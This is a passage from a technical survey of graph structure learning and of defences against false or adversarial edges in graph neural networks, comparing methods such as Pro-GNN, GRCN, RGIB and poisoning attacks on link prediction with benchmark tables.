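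where S is symmetric and its entries lie between 0 and 1. The first term is the sum of squared changes to the entries, which keeps S close to the given graph A. The α term is the sum of the entries of S, so it favours a sparse graph. The β term is the nuclear norm, which PTDNet also uses to push a graph towards low rank. The γ term is the GNN's loss on the labelled nodes. In the λ term, $\hat{L}$ is a normalised matrix computed from S, and the whole term equals

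$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2$$

where $d_i$ is node i's total edge weight in S. This sum is large when strong edges join nodes with different features.

A simplified version shows what these terms do to a single edge. If we keep only the closeness, sparsity and feature terms, and leave out the scaling by degree, each entry has its own solution:

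$$S_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; A_{ij} - \frac{\alpha}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{4}\|x_i-x_j\|^2\right)$$

An existing edge loses weight as its two nodes become less similar, and it disappears beyond a certain distance. This is a graded form of the Jaccard rule. A pair without an edge has $A_{ij}=0$, and in this version only the low-rank term or the GNN's loss can raise it above zero.

Pro-GNN starts with S = A and random GNN weights, and then repeats five steps:

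1. Take a gradient step on S for the closeness, feature and GNN terms.
2. Compute the singular values of S and subtract a fixed amount from each, replacing negative results with zero.
3. Subtract a fixed amount from every entry of S, again stopping at zero.
4. Average S with its transpose and limit its entries to between 0 and 1.
5. Train the GNN for several steps on the new S.

The low-rank and sparsity terms each have their own step because neither has a gradient everywhere. The graph of two 16-node clusters with one false edge between them shows why the two steps work well together. The false edge adds two weak patterns, with singular values of 0.93 and 0.94, to two strong ones near 16. Subtracting 0.95 from every singular value removes the weak patterns. As with GCN-SVD, a trace of the false edge remains with a weight of 0.11, and each of its endpoints has links of about 0.06 to the other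 nodes in the wrong cluster. Genuine edges have a weight of about 0.94. Subtracting 0.15 from every entry then removes all links between the clusters and leaves the genuine edges at about 0.79. Real runs use many small steps, and the closeness term pulls S back towards the given graph each time.

### What Pro-GNN gained, and what it cost

Jin and colleagues trained on 10% of the nodes and attacked each graph before training. The table gives accuracy on the clean graph and under Metattack with a budget of 25%. The "no edges" column gives results for a GCN with every edge removed, which is an MLP.

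| Graph | GCN, clean | Pro-GNN, clean | GCN, attacked | GCN-Jaccard, attacked | No edges | Pro-GNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.5% | 83.0% | 47.5% | 60.8% | 62.1% | 69.7% |
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 73.3% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| Pubmed | 87.2% | 87.3% | 75.5% | 83.7% | 84.1% | 86.8% |
| Political blogs | 95.7% | 93.2% | 49.2% | – | 51.8% | 63.2% |

Pro-GNN beat the attacked GCN by 22 points on Cora, but the model without edges by only 7.6 points. The smaller margin measures how much useful information Pro-GNN recovered from the damaged graph. GCN-Jaccard did worse than the model without edges on all three citation graphs, so removing every edge would have been a better defence at this attack budget. The political blogs have no features, so the model without edges is close to guessing between two classes. Pro-GNN did better, but its accuracy was still 30 points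 lower than on the clean graph.

Under heavy attack, much of Pro-GNN's accuracy came from features. On Cora with a 25% attack budget, Pro-GNN without the feature term reached only 56.5% accuracy, less than the model without edges. At 5%, it reached 82.8%, slightly more than the full method. Learning the graph first and training the GNN afterwards worked well under strong attacks but poorly under weak ones. Pro-GNN also outperformed the other defences when Jin and colleagues added up to as many random edges as the graph originally had. These results cover only attacks that ignore the defence, not attacks aimed at Pro-GNN itself.

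For the version of Cora in these tests, Pro-GNN has to learn the 6.2 million entries of S with fewer than 250 labelled nodes to guide it. Every round also needs a singular value decomposition of the whole matrix. In *OpenGSL*, a benchmark of GSL methods, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured Pro-GNN's training time on Cora at 190 times that of a GCN. And because Pro-GNN fits a number to each pair of nodes in one graph, its result can't be used on another graph.

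### GRCN, IDGL and RS-GNN

GRCN and IDGL, both from 2020, don't need a separate number for every pair. GRCN uses a second GNN to compute representations E from the old graph and the features. It scores every pair by the product of the two nodes' representations and keeps the highest scores in each row:

$$E = \text{GNN}_S(A, X), \qquad S = \text{TopK}(E E^\top)$$

It makes S symmetric, adds it to the original graph, and trains both GNNs on the prediction loss.

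IDGL scores pairs of nodes by weighted cosine similarity. In each round, it computes new node representations from the current graph, then uses them to build a new graph. To save time on large graphs, it compares nodes with a few hundred "anchor" nodes instead of with each other. With 500 anchors, ogbn-arxiv needs about 85 million comparisons instead of 14.3 billion.

RS-GNN (2022) is designed for noisy graphs with few labels. According to *Topology-Aware Gaussian Graph Repair for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (Goel and Kanniainen, 2026), it learns a graph that is cleaner and denser than the original. The extra density plausibly helps when labels are scarce, because it brings more nodes within reach of a labelled one.

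### How many new edges a method needs

Similarity-based methods often add far more edges than the original graph contains. In *Informative Graph Structure Learning*, Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the number of edges added by GRCN and a newer method, RWGSL. On Cora, both methods lowered accuracy when they added fewer than about four times the original number of edges. GRCN worked best when it added 36 times the original number, or about 140 new neighbours per paper, although the average topic in Cora has only 387 papers.

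Han and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because the nodes most similar to a given node also resemble each other. If N neighbours all have a cosine similarity of at least ε to a node, their average similarity to one another is at least

$$\frac{N\varepsilon^2-1}{N-1}$$

For 20 neighbours and ε = 0.9, this is 0.8. Averaging 20 nearly identical nodes provides little more information than one of them does. Han and colleagues also prove that one more round of averaging over such nodes can change a node's loss only slightly. They present this as a limit on the gain, but it also applies to the harm.

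Their method, InGSL, is an add-on that thins the new edges. It multiplies each edge's similarity by a trained score, computed from the two nodes' representations, and drops edges whose product is too low. An extra loss term favors thinned graphs that give each node almost the same representation as the full set of candidate edges did. With half of the added edges removed, GRCN's accuracy was 85.3% on Cora and 79.2% on Pubmed using InGSL, compared with 83.5% and 74.6% when keeping the most similar half. The graph is still not sparse, because removing half of the added edges only reduces them from 36 to 18 times the original number of edges.

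On ogbn-arxiv, GRCN ran out of memory. The best combination in the main tests, RWGSL with InGSL, reached 71.7%, the same accuracy Hu and colleagues reported for a plain GCN on the original graph. Although InGSL thins the graph, adding it to IDGL there raised training time from 121 to 159 seconds and memory from 14.8 to 19.9 gigabytes.

To test robustness to noise, Han and colleagues added or removed random edges on Cora and Citeseer, and ran Metattack with budgets of up to 25%. GRCN with InGSL was more accurate than ordinary GRCN at every level, and its advantage grew with the amount of perturbation. They plot these results without giving exact figures, and compare only versions of GRCN. The results therefore favour thinning by InGSL over thinning by similarity, but do not show whether any version beats a model that ignores the edges.

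Goel and Kanniainen repair the graph once, before training, with a fixed formula. For two nodes whose features have cosine similarity ρ, the distance is δ = 1 − ρ, and the weight of a new edge is proportional to

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\delta_{ij}^2}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the distance from node i to one of its nearest neighbours in feature space, for example its tenth nearest, so the scale adapts to how crowded the node's surroundings are. At a distance of 0.6, K is 0.37 if both σ values are 0.6, and 0.57 if both are 0.8. The method connects each node to its k best new neighbours. It keeps the old edges but reweights them according to feature similarity, shared neighbours and differences in degree.

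Goel and Kanniainen randomly added or deleted edges in citation graphs, and in both cases this repair made a GCN more accurate. Most of the gain came from the edges the repair added between similar nodes. Reweighting the old edges helped mainly when the graph was incomplete. In these tests, diluting false edges therefore improved the GCN more than trying to identify them. Goel and Kanniainen did not test the repair against attacks.

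### GSL methods under equal conditions

Published GSL results are hard to compare because they use different splits and tuning. Zhou and colleagues reran 13 methods on ten datasets and averaged ten runs. On each dataset, every method had the same splits and tuning budget. For five of these datasets, the table compares the best GSL result with the results of simpler models. APPNP, which always keeps part of a node's own prediction, uses the original graph.

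| Graph | GCN without edges | GCN | APPNP | Best GSL method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 59.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 84.6% (GRCN) |
| Citeseer | – | 71.3% | 71.9% | 75.2% (LDS) |
| BlogCatalog | 85.1% | 76.1% | 93.7% | 95.3% (SUBLIME) |
| Flickr | – | 61.6% | 83.6% | 89.9% (WSGNN) |
| Roman-Empire | 66.0% | 70.4% | – | 65.4% (SLAPS) |

Picking the best of 13 methods makes GSL look better than it would in practice, since nobody knows in advance which method will win. Pro-GNN scored 80.3% on Cora, below the GCN. No method beat the GCN on Roman-Empire, on Questions (where the task is to predict which users stay active on a website), or on a graph of words that often occur together.

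The largest gains are on BlogCatalog and Flickr, two social networks. On BlogCatalog, SUBLIME improved on the GCN by 19 points, but APPNP improved on the GCN by almost 18 using the original graph, and removing all the edges improved on it by nine. On Flickr, SUBLIME improved on the GCN by 28 points and APPNP by 22. Most of the gain was therefore available without learning a graph, from a model that preserves a node's own features when averaging over its neighbors.

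Zhou and colleagues also checked whether learned graphs are more homophilous than the originals. On graphs that already had high homophily, the learned versions had about the same level or less, even when the method was designed to raise it. On heterophilous graphs, homophily usually rose a lot. But higher homophily didn't reliably mean higher accuracy. Across methods, the correlation between the two was 0.86 on BlogCatalog, 0.87 on Flickr, 0.29 on Cora, −0.50 on Citeseer and −0.84 on the word graph. These coefficients are rough because only a handful of methods produce a single graph whose homophily can be measured, but they don't support choosing a learned graph by its homophily instead of its accuracy on held-out nodes.

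The learned graphs did contain usable information. Zhou and colleagues saved them and trained new models on them from scratch. With GRCN's graph, a GCN's accuracy on Cora rose from 82.0% to 84.0%, while the accuracy of LINK, a simple classifier that uses only the edges, rose from 50.1% to 81.8%. LINK probably improved so much because GRCN chose the new edges using the features and training labels, which gave LINK some of that information indirectly. A model that already uses the features, such as a GCN, has much less to gain.

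Graph size limits these methods in practice. On the Questions dataset, which has 48,921 nodes, nine of the 13 methods ran out of memory or failed to finish within 24 hours. IDGL, one of the four that finished, had an AUC of exactly 0.50, no better than chance.

### Replacing the learned graph with the original

A GSL method usually differs from a plain GCN in more than its graph. It may have extra parameters, pretrained representations or additional loss terms, and any of these could explain a gain. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the graph in two ways.

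One experiment added GSL to a GCN, SGC, GraphSAGE and GAT on 14 datasets. It combined several ways of choosing edges and merging graphs, and gave the models with and without GSL the same choice of input representations. GSL did not consistently improve any of the four GNNs. On Roman-Empire, the GCN scored 81.5% on the original graph and at most 72.6% with GSL. On Cora, the GAT scored 88.0% without GSL and at most 87.0% with it. Using the outputs of a pretrained MLP or GCN as input did help on several small graphs. The experiment used half of all nodes for training, far more than the 140 labels in the standard Cora split, so it provides little evidence about whether GSL helps when labels are scarce.

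The other experiment replaced the learned graph in eight published GSL methods with the original graph, keeping the rest of each method unchanged. Another variant replaced message passing on the learned graph with an MLP. Times are in seconds per training round, as listed in the paper.

| Method and graph | Learned graph | Original graph | MLP instead | Time, learned | Time, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
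| GRCN, Cora | 83.8% | 81.7% | 79.4% | 13 | 2 |
| WRGAT, Pubmed | 88.8% | 88.9% | 80.3% | 421.6 | 26.5 |
| WRGCN, Cora | 88.3% | 88.3% | 70.0% | 23.7 | 3.9 |

WRGAT and WRGCN add edges between nodes whose surroundings have a similar structure. Both reached the same accuracy with the original graph in about a sixth of the time or less. GRCN is an exception on Cora, where the learned graph improved accuracy by 2.2 points.

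Zheng, Zhang and colleagues conclude that GSL is unnecessary in most cases. Their results support this for many datasets, but less clearly for Cora, where the learned graph was better for six of the eight methods. The average gain on Cora across all eight methods was 1.4 points, and GloGNN gained 4.6. The average gain was 0.3 points on Citeseer, and the average loss was 0.7 points on Minesweeper, a synthetic graph based on the computer game.

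Some of the comparisons are also less controlled than they look. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues took the learned-graph figures for five of the methods, including GRCN and IDGL, from OpenGSL, but ran the versions without a learned graph themselves. The copied figures don't always match those in OpenGSL. OpenGSL reports 84.6% for GRCN on Cora, which would raise the gain from 2.2 to 2.9 points. For IDGL on Pubmed, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues list 76.6% with the learned graph and 73.5% with the original. OpenGSL reports 82.8% for the learned graph, which would raise the gain from about three points to about nine.

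### Whether new edges can add information

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues also argue that GSL can't help in principle. Let B be the node representations that a method uses to build its graph, Y the labels, and B′ the result of averaging B over the new neighbours. Their theorem states that

$$I(Y; B') \le I(Y; B)$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The argument is that B′ is computed from B, and processing data can't create information about Y that the data lacked. If so, an MLP that receives B should do at least as well as a GCN that averages B over the learned graph.

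The proof gives each class a single representation and writes the average as a mixture of these. A real classifier, however, has to label individual nodes. For a node u, the average $B'_u$ includes other nodes' representations, which can't be computed from $B_u$ alone. The inequality therefore holds for u only if the other nodes provide no further information about u's label once $B_u$ is known.

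This condition holds, for example, when the nodes are independent of each other, B consists of raw features, and the new edges depend only on B. Another node's features then reveal nothing about u's label. This was the case in the earlier example of keeping only same-sign neighbours, where accuracy was 84% both before and after averaging. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar case on simulated graphs of 1,000 nodes, linking each node to the five with the most similar features. As their theorem predicts, the GCN on the new graph did about as well as an MLP.

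The condition fails when the merged graph keeps the original edges, as in GRCN and IDGL. In the earlier CSBM example with 80% same-class edges, averaging over the neighbours raised accuracy from 84% to 97%, because the original edges indicate which other nodes probably share u's class. The condition can also fail when a GNN computes B on the original graph, because another node's representation may include features of nodes two steps from u that $B_u$ lacks.

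Even when the inequality holds, it describes the best possible classifier, and a model trained on few labels may fall far short of that. A graph built from features lets unlabelled nodes take part in training, whereas an ordinary MLP can't use them. Zhou and colleagues tested this by hiding the original edges of Cora. A GCN with no edges scored 59.0%, GRCN 70.2%, and SLAPS, which builds its graph from features alone, 72.3%. A GCN on a graph linking each paper to those with the most similar words scored only 54.8%, so the gain depended on learning which features to compare.

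Results were more mixed in *UGSL* (Fatemi, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2023), which studied GSL without input graphs. On Cora, a GCN using a graph learned from features scored 65.3%, while an MLP scored 49.6%. On Amazon Photo, the MLP did better, scoring 87.2% against the GCN's 79.9%. Learning a graph from features can therefore help a lot when labels are scarce, but it doesn't always.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues also prove that accuracy is at most (I + log 2)/log C for C equally common classes. With two classes, this limit is never below 100%, so it doesn't constrain accuracy. More generally, a lower limit doesn't prove that accuracy is lower. They note that their analysis doesn't cover methods that optimise the graph directly, such as Pro-GNN, for which they rely on experiments.

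### What happens when the edges are corrupted

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues ran their comparisons on the benchmarks as published. On Cora, 81% of the edges join papers on the same topic, so there is little to repair. A method that gains nothing there might still be useful on a graph with many false edges.

Zhou and colleagues tested several of the same GSL methods on Cora and Citeseer with random edges added and under Metattack with a GCN surrogate. Most GSL methods lost accuracy more slowly than the GCN. SUBLIME, which learns its graph without labels by comparing it with a slowly updated version of the original, was especially robust. These results, again given as curves, agree with Jin and colleagues' results for Pro-GNN and Han and colleagues' for GRCN. So the finding that GSL adds little on clean benchmarks doesn't hold for damaged graphs.

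These tests don't show that the learned edges cause the robustness, because they leave out the swap that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues made on clean graphs. GRCN might withstand noise partly because of its second GNN, and SUBLIME partly because it trains without labels. The tests also need a stronger baseline than a GCN. SLAPS doesn't use the original edges, so its 72.3% accuracy on Cora stays the same no matter how many false edges an attacker adds. If a GSL method that uses the damaged graph scores lower than that, discarding the edges and learning a graph from the features would be better.

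Someone considering GSL for a noisy graph can make both comparisons on their own data by training the chosen method with its learned graph, with the original noisy graph, and with a graph learned from features alone. If the learned graph outperforms only the noisy one, the original edges are contributing nothing. If it outperforms neither, any improvement over a GCN comes from the rest of the method, and the user can save the time and memory needed to learn the graph.

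## Cleaning a graph for link prediction

In node classification, the edges are only input, and the labels come from elsewhere. A link predictor passes messages along known edges and also learns from them which pairs of nodes should get a high score. A false edge can therefore both distort the representations and act as a wrong training label. Cleaning the input graph solves the first problem but doesn't correct the training labels.

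### One false edge as input and as label

The usual model has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder, for example a GCN, computes a representation $h_i$ for each node from the features and the input edges. The decoder multiplies the representations of two nodes to get a score, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability:

$$\phi_{ij} = h_i^\top h_j, \qquad \hat{y}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\phi_{ij}}}$$

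Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(i,j)} \Big[\, y_{ij}\log \hat{y}_{ij} + (1-y_{ij})\log(1-\hat{y}_{ij}) \Big]$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 for known edges and 0 for negative examples, which are usually random unlinked pairs.

Suppose nodes link only within their own group, and each node's feature is +1 in group A and −1 in group B. Node v has three neighbours in group A, and node w has three in group B. Without trained weights, averaging leaves v at +1 and w at −1. The pair (v, w) then has a score of −1, which gives a link probability of 27%, while v and another group A node have a score of +1 and a link probability of 73%.

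A false edge between v and w in the input makes all of v's predictions less reliable. It lowers v's average to (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. The predicted probability of a link then falls from 73% to 65% between v and another group A node, and rises from 27% to 35% between v and any other group B node.

The same edge does a different kind of damage when it is used as a label. The gradient of the loss with respect to a pair's score is $\hat{y} - y$. For a genuine edge with a predicted probability of 73%, this is −0.27, so training raises the score slightly. For the false edge, with a predicted probability of 27%, it is −0.73, so training raises the score almost three times as strongly when it should lower it. Because all pairs share the encoder's weights, this update also changes the scores of other pairs.

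Some implementations use each training edge as both input and label, which makes false edges harder to detect. When the false edge between v and w is also an input, averaging moves the two nodes closer together and raises their predicted link probability from 27% to 41%, so the false label is less surprising.

Missing edges cause the opposite error, because a random negative example may be a real link that nobody recorded. This rarely matters in a sparse graph. If Cora were missing as many citations as it contains, only about 0.14% of its 3.66 million unlinked pairs would be wrong negatives. By comparison, adding false edges equal to 40% of the existing ones would make 29% of the positive labels wrong. Missing edges matter more if a method picks difficult negatives, such as unlinked nodes with many common neighbours, because these pairs are the most likely to be missing links.

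Filters that remove edges between unlike nodes carry an extra risk in link prediction, because they can delete positive labels as well as input edges. In a knowledge graph, "place of birth" edges join people to towns, which have few features in common. A similarity filter would delete these edges, and the model would learn from the remaining examples that people and towns don't link. If the filter also cleans the validation edges, validation scores won't show the mistake.

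### Noise in the input, in the labels and in both

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Bilateral Edge Noise for Robust Link Prediction*, examined false edges in both roles. They start from a clean graph A and add a set of new edges A′:

$$\tilde{A} = A + A', \qquad A' \odot A = 0, \qquad \varepsilon_a = \frac{|\tilde{A}| - |A|}{|A|}$$

Here |A| is the number of nonzero entries in A, and the middle condition means that A′ contains no existing edge. The label noise $\varepsilon_y$ is defined the same way for the positive training labels. "Bilateral" noise of 40% sets both ratios to 40%, so 29% of the input edges and 29% of the positive labels are false.

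Zhou and colleagues split the edges into 85% for training, 5% for validation and 10% for testing, then added the noise, so the test edges stayed clean. They tested GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE with two, four and six layers on six graphs. The table shows the AUC of an undefended four-layer GCN. AUC here is the probability that a real link scores higher than a negative example.

| Graph | Clean | Labels only, 40% | Input only, 40% | Both, 20% | Both, 40% | Both, 60% |
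|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.869 | 0.805 | 0.786 | 0.811 | 0.742 | 0.697 |
| Citeseer | 0.832 | 0.785 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.738 | 0.709 |
| Pubmed | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.876 | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| Facebook | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.967 | 0.983 | 0.952 | 0.944 |
| Chameleon | 0.979 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.962 | 0.950 | 0.927 |
| Squirrel | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.941 | 0.939 |

The other two GNNs also lost accuracy. With two layers and 40% noise on both sides, the AUC on Cora fell from 0.918 to 0.843 for the GCN, from 0.908 to 0.849 for the GAT, and from 0.905 to 0.852 for GraphSAGE.

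Zhou and colleagues conclude that noise on both sides does much more damage than noise on one side. This is true on Cora, Citeseer and Facebook, but on Pubmed, Chameleon and Squirrel, false input edges alone did about as much damage as both kinds together.

False labels do relatively little harm here, probably because of how the experiment creates them. Both the false positives and the negative examples are random pairs. Suppose a certain kind of pair is r times as common among real edges as among random pairs, and training uses c negatives for every real edge. The share of such pairs with a positive label is then

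$$\frac{r + \varepsilon_y}{r + \varepsilon_y + c}$$

This share increases with r at every noise level. The false labels change the probabilities, but an ideal model would still rank all pairs in the same order and have the same AUC. Models trained on few edges fall short of this ideal, which may be why false labels did the most harm on the small citation graphs.

### The collapse of edge representations

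To explain the losses, Zhou and colleagues measured how much the representation of a pair of nodes changes when they randomly perturb the graph. They compute this representation by multiplying the two nodes' representations entry by entry. On Cora, the average distance between two perturbed versions rose from 0.616 for a model trained on clean data to 0.732 with 60% noise on both sides. On Citeseer, it rose from 0.445 to 0.696. They also plotted the directions of the pair representations on a circle. With more noise, the directions concentrated in a few regions instead of spreading out. They call this collapse, and it makes real links harder to tell from other pairs.

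Stability alone does not show that a model works well, since a model that gave every pair the same representation would be perfectly stable and useless. On Cora with 40% noise, PTDNet's representations changed less than those of Zhou and colleagues' contrastive method (0.490 against 0.578), but its AUC was ten points lower.

### The Robust Graph Information Bottleneck

An information bottleneck trains a representation to keep what helps predict the labels and discard everything else. Let R be the representations of node pairs, Ã the noisy input graph and Ỹ the noisy labels. The earlier graph information bottleneck maximises the mutual information I(R; Ỹ) while limiting I(R; Ã). It filters the input but treats all the labels as correct.

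The Robust Graph Information Bottleneck (RGIB) adds limits for both sources of noise:

$$\min\; -I(R;\tilde{Y}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \gamma_H^- < H(R) < \gamma_H^+, \quad I(R;\tilde{Y}\mid\tilde{A}) < \gamma_Y, \quad I(R;\tilde{A}\mid\tilde{Y}) < \gamma_A$$

Each γ is a limit. H(R), the entropy of the representations, measures how varied they are. Its lower limit prevents collapse and its upper limit discourages overfitting. I(R; Ỹ | Ã) measures the information in R about the labels that the graph can't explain, such as memorised false labels. I(R; Ã | Ỹ) measures the information in R about the graph that is unrelated to the labels, such as the effects of false input edges.

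Nobody can compute these quantities directly for a GNN, so Zhou and colleagues built two approximations. The contrastive version, RGIB-SSL, makes two altered copies of the graph in every training round, by randomly removing edges or hiding features. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_u \mathcal{L}_{\text{unif}}$$

The first term is the usual loss on the noisy labels. The alignment term pulls together the two representations of the same pair and pushes apart those of different pairs. The uniformity term sums $e^{-\|r_{ij}-r_{mn}\|^2}$ over pairs of pairs, so it is large when many representations are close together. The alignment and uniformity terms don't use the labels, so false labels don't affect them.

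RGIB-SSL still needs the labels. With a four-layer GraphSAGE on Cora and 60% noise in both the input edges and the edge labels, it had an AUC of 0.860. Removing the label term lowered the AUC to 0.748, removing the alignment term lowered it to 0.819, and removing the uniformity term lowered it to 0.836.

The other version, RGIB-REP, explicitly selects edges and labels. It uses the GNN's own scores to give every input edge and every positive label a probability $P_{ij}$ of being kept, then draws a random selection. The GNN runs on the selected edges and trains on the selected labels. A penalty keeps the probabilities close to a constant τ:

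$$\sum_{(i,j)} D(P_{ij}), \qquad D(p) = p\,\log(p/\tau) + (1-p)\,\log\big((1-p)/(1-\tau)\big)$$

The loss includes this penalty once for the input edges and once for the labels. An edge is likely to be kept if the model already scores it as plausible, so this selection can also reinforce the model's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues prove that selecting exactly the clean edges and labels minimises the RGIB-REP objective. But the proof assumes that a GNN trained on the clean selection predicts its labels almost perfectly, and it doesn't show that training will find this selection.

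### How RGIB compares with edge filters

The next table gives the AUC with 40% noise on both sides. All columns are for a GCN.

| Method | Cora, 2 layers | Cora, 4 layers | Citeseer, 4 layers | Pubmed, 4 layers | Facebook, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.843 | 0.742 | 0.738 | 0.875 | 0.952 |
| DropEdge | 0.831 | 0.742 | 0.739 | 0.848 | 0.968 |
| NeuralSparse | 0.850 | 0.732 | 0.740 | 0.873 | 0.964 |
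| PTDNet | 0.845 | 0.756 | 0.742 | 0.873 | 0.967 |
| Jaccard filter | 0.846 | 0.750 | 0.732 | 0.880 | 0.958 |
| RGIB-REP | 0.852 | 0.797 | 0.752 | 0.883 | 0.977 |
| RGIB-SSL | 0.900 | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.892 | 0.971 |

The four edge filters changed the AUC on the citation graphs by less than three points. They sometimes helped more when only the input was noisy. With 40% false input edges, PTDNet raised the AUC on Cora from 0.786 to 0.821. On clean data, the Jaccard filter lowered the AUC on all six graphs by 0.8 to 3.5 points, so it was deleting useful edges.

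RGIB-SSL did much better on Cora and Citeseer, but not all of this gain comes from handling noise. With four layers on clean Cora data, it raised the AUC from 0.869 to 0.926, which is about half of its gain at 40% noise.

Depth also affected the results. Zhou and colleagues' main comparison uses four layers, a depth at which the undefended GCN does poorly. At 40% noise, an undefended two-layer GCN outperformed both four-layer versions of RGIB on four of the six graphs. On Pubmed, it reached 0.927, compared with 0.892 for RGIB-SSL. It therefore makes sense to try fewer layers on a noisy graph before adding a defence. On Cora, RGIB-SSL still improved a two-layer GCN by 5.7 points, but RGIB-REP's gain of 0.9 points was smaller than the variation between runs.

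The gains were also small on two larger graphs. With 40% noise, the AUC of a four-layer GCN fell from 0.908 to 0.849 on PPI and from 0.914 to 0.871 on Yelp. The better version of RGIB raised the AUC to 0.861 on PPI and 0.891 on Yelp. RGIB increased training time by at most 13% on Yelp.

None of these comparisons includes an MLP baseline. It would still learn from false labels, but false input edges couldn't affect it.

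### Pruning clean graphs for link prediction

The original tests of PTDNet also covered link prediction, on clean citation graphs. They used a graph autoencoder with a GCN encoder and the inner-product decoder, and held out 10% of the edges for testing. The table gives the AUC.

| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.910 | 0.895 | 0.964 |
| DropEdge | 0.881 | 0.862 | 0.859 |
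| NeuralSparse | 0.901 | 0.899 | 0.926 |
| PTDNet | 0.916 | 0.918 | 0.963 |

PTDNet gained 2.3 points on Citeseer but made little difference on Cora and Pubmed. DropEdge did worse than the plain GCN on all three graphs, and by more than ten points on Pubmed. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, however, DropEdge slightly improved a four-layer GCN on clean Pubmed data, from 0.918 to 0.934. Depth may explain the difference, since DropEdge mainly helps deep GCNs and a standard graph autoencoder has only two layers.

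Later methods have tried to adapt pruning to this task. *CORE* (2024) uses a link predictor to add edges that may be missing, then removes the edges that contribute little to the prediction. It treats each candidate link as a separate problem with its own small subgraph, so it can keep an edge for one prediction and remove it for another.

A method that handles false edges well in node classification may have no advantage in link prediction. *NoiseHGNN* (2024) presents a model for graphs with erroneous links, but on link prediction the model performed only about as well as SlotGAT, an ordinary GNN for graphs with several types of node. It was 0.13 points ahead on a ranking measure on one of the two datasets and came second on the other.

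False labels can also enter a model whose final task is node classification. The method of In and colleagues learns a cleaner graph partly by predicting the recorded edges. They note that false edges give this step inaccurate supervision, which makes false edges harder to tell from genuine ones.

### Tests on graphs with natural noise

Outside evidence may help when the edges of interest are unreliable. Gu, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Learning on Noisy Graphs via Latent Space Constraints with External Knowledge*, tested this on a small network of proteins and metabolites, the small molecules involved in a cell's chemistry. The links between proteins came from STRING, a database that includes many indirect associations, while those between proteins and metabolites came from KEGG, whose curators rely on biochemical experiments.

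The method trains one encoder on the whole network and another on a version without the protein–protein links. An extra loss term penalises differences between the two encoders' protein representations, so a protein–protein link has less influence if the metabolite data don't support it. The AUC was 0.92 with protein links alone, 0.94 with both kinds of link, and 0.96 with the extra loss term.

These figures measure how well each model predicts held-out links, but those links came from the same noisy data as the training links. A model that learned the systematic errors in the protein data could therefore score well too. Gu and colleagues argue that the extra term can't do harm, because they choose its weight on validation data, but this safeguard depends on how accurate the validation links are.

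A knowledge graph provides a much larger test. *HeRE* (Keinan, Cohen and Tsarfaty, 2026) used facts from Wikidata, each a triple of two entities and the relation between them, such as a person, a town and "place of birth". It matched these facts with passages from Hebrew Wikipedia that mention both entities. Many of these passages don't state the relation, so three language models checked each match, and the cleaned graph kept only triples that all three accepted.

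Keinan and colleagues then trained TransE, a link predictor that learns a vector for each entity and relation so that the subject's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the object's. TransE is not a GNN, so this experiment tests the effect of noisy training labels but not noisy message passing. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 if the correct entity always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

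| Training graph | Triples | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| All triples | 1,479,292 | 0.161 |
| Triples that all three models accepted | 840,991 | 0.093 |
| Random sample of the same size | 840,991 | 0.075 |

The cleaned graph outperformed the random sample by 24%, but training on all the triples was far better than either. Keeping every triple and sampling them in proportion to the models' confidence gave 0.150, slightly worse than treating them all equally.

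A rejected triple in this dataset is usually still true, because it comes from Wikidata and the language models judged only that a particular passage did not state it. This probably explains much of the full graph's advantage. The comparison with the random sample is biased towards cleaning, because Keinan and colleagues drew the test triples from the cleaned graph. The experiment therefore shows that deleting poorly supported edges can make link prediction worse, but it provides little evidence about how to handle edges that are wrong.

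### Attacks on link prediction

An attacker may want a model to predict a link that doesn't exist, such as a recommendation for a fraudulent shop, or to miss one that does. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction*, tested both goals against a variational graph autoencoder, which represents each node by a probability distribution instead of a single point. Their poisoning attack resembles Metattack but sums the attack loss over all the surrogate's training rounds.

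The table shows the share of 20 attempts that succeeded when the attacker could change 1% of the edges. "Best earlier attack" is the most successful of the four older methods in the comparison.

| Goal and graph | Random rewiring | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a predicted link, Cora | 15% | 65% | 100% |
| Create a predicted link, Citeseer | 15% | 60% | 100% |
| Create a predicted link, Pubmed | 15% | 65% | 90% |
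| Remove a predicted link, Cora | 10% | 35% | 45% |
| Remove a predicted link, Citeseer | 10% | 40% | 45% |
| Remove a predicted link, Pubmed | 10% | 40% | 40% |

Creating a predicted link was much easier than removing one. The differences in the last three rows are at most two successes out of 20 attempts, so they don't show that the new attack is better at removing links.

A budget of 1% is large for influencing the prediction for one pair of nodes. It allows 54 changes on Cora, where an average node has only four neighbours, and 443 on Pubmed. A useful control would be to add only the edge between the two target nodes, because a model that trains on this edge as a positive label may well predict it.

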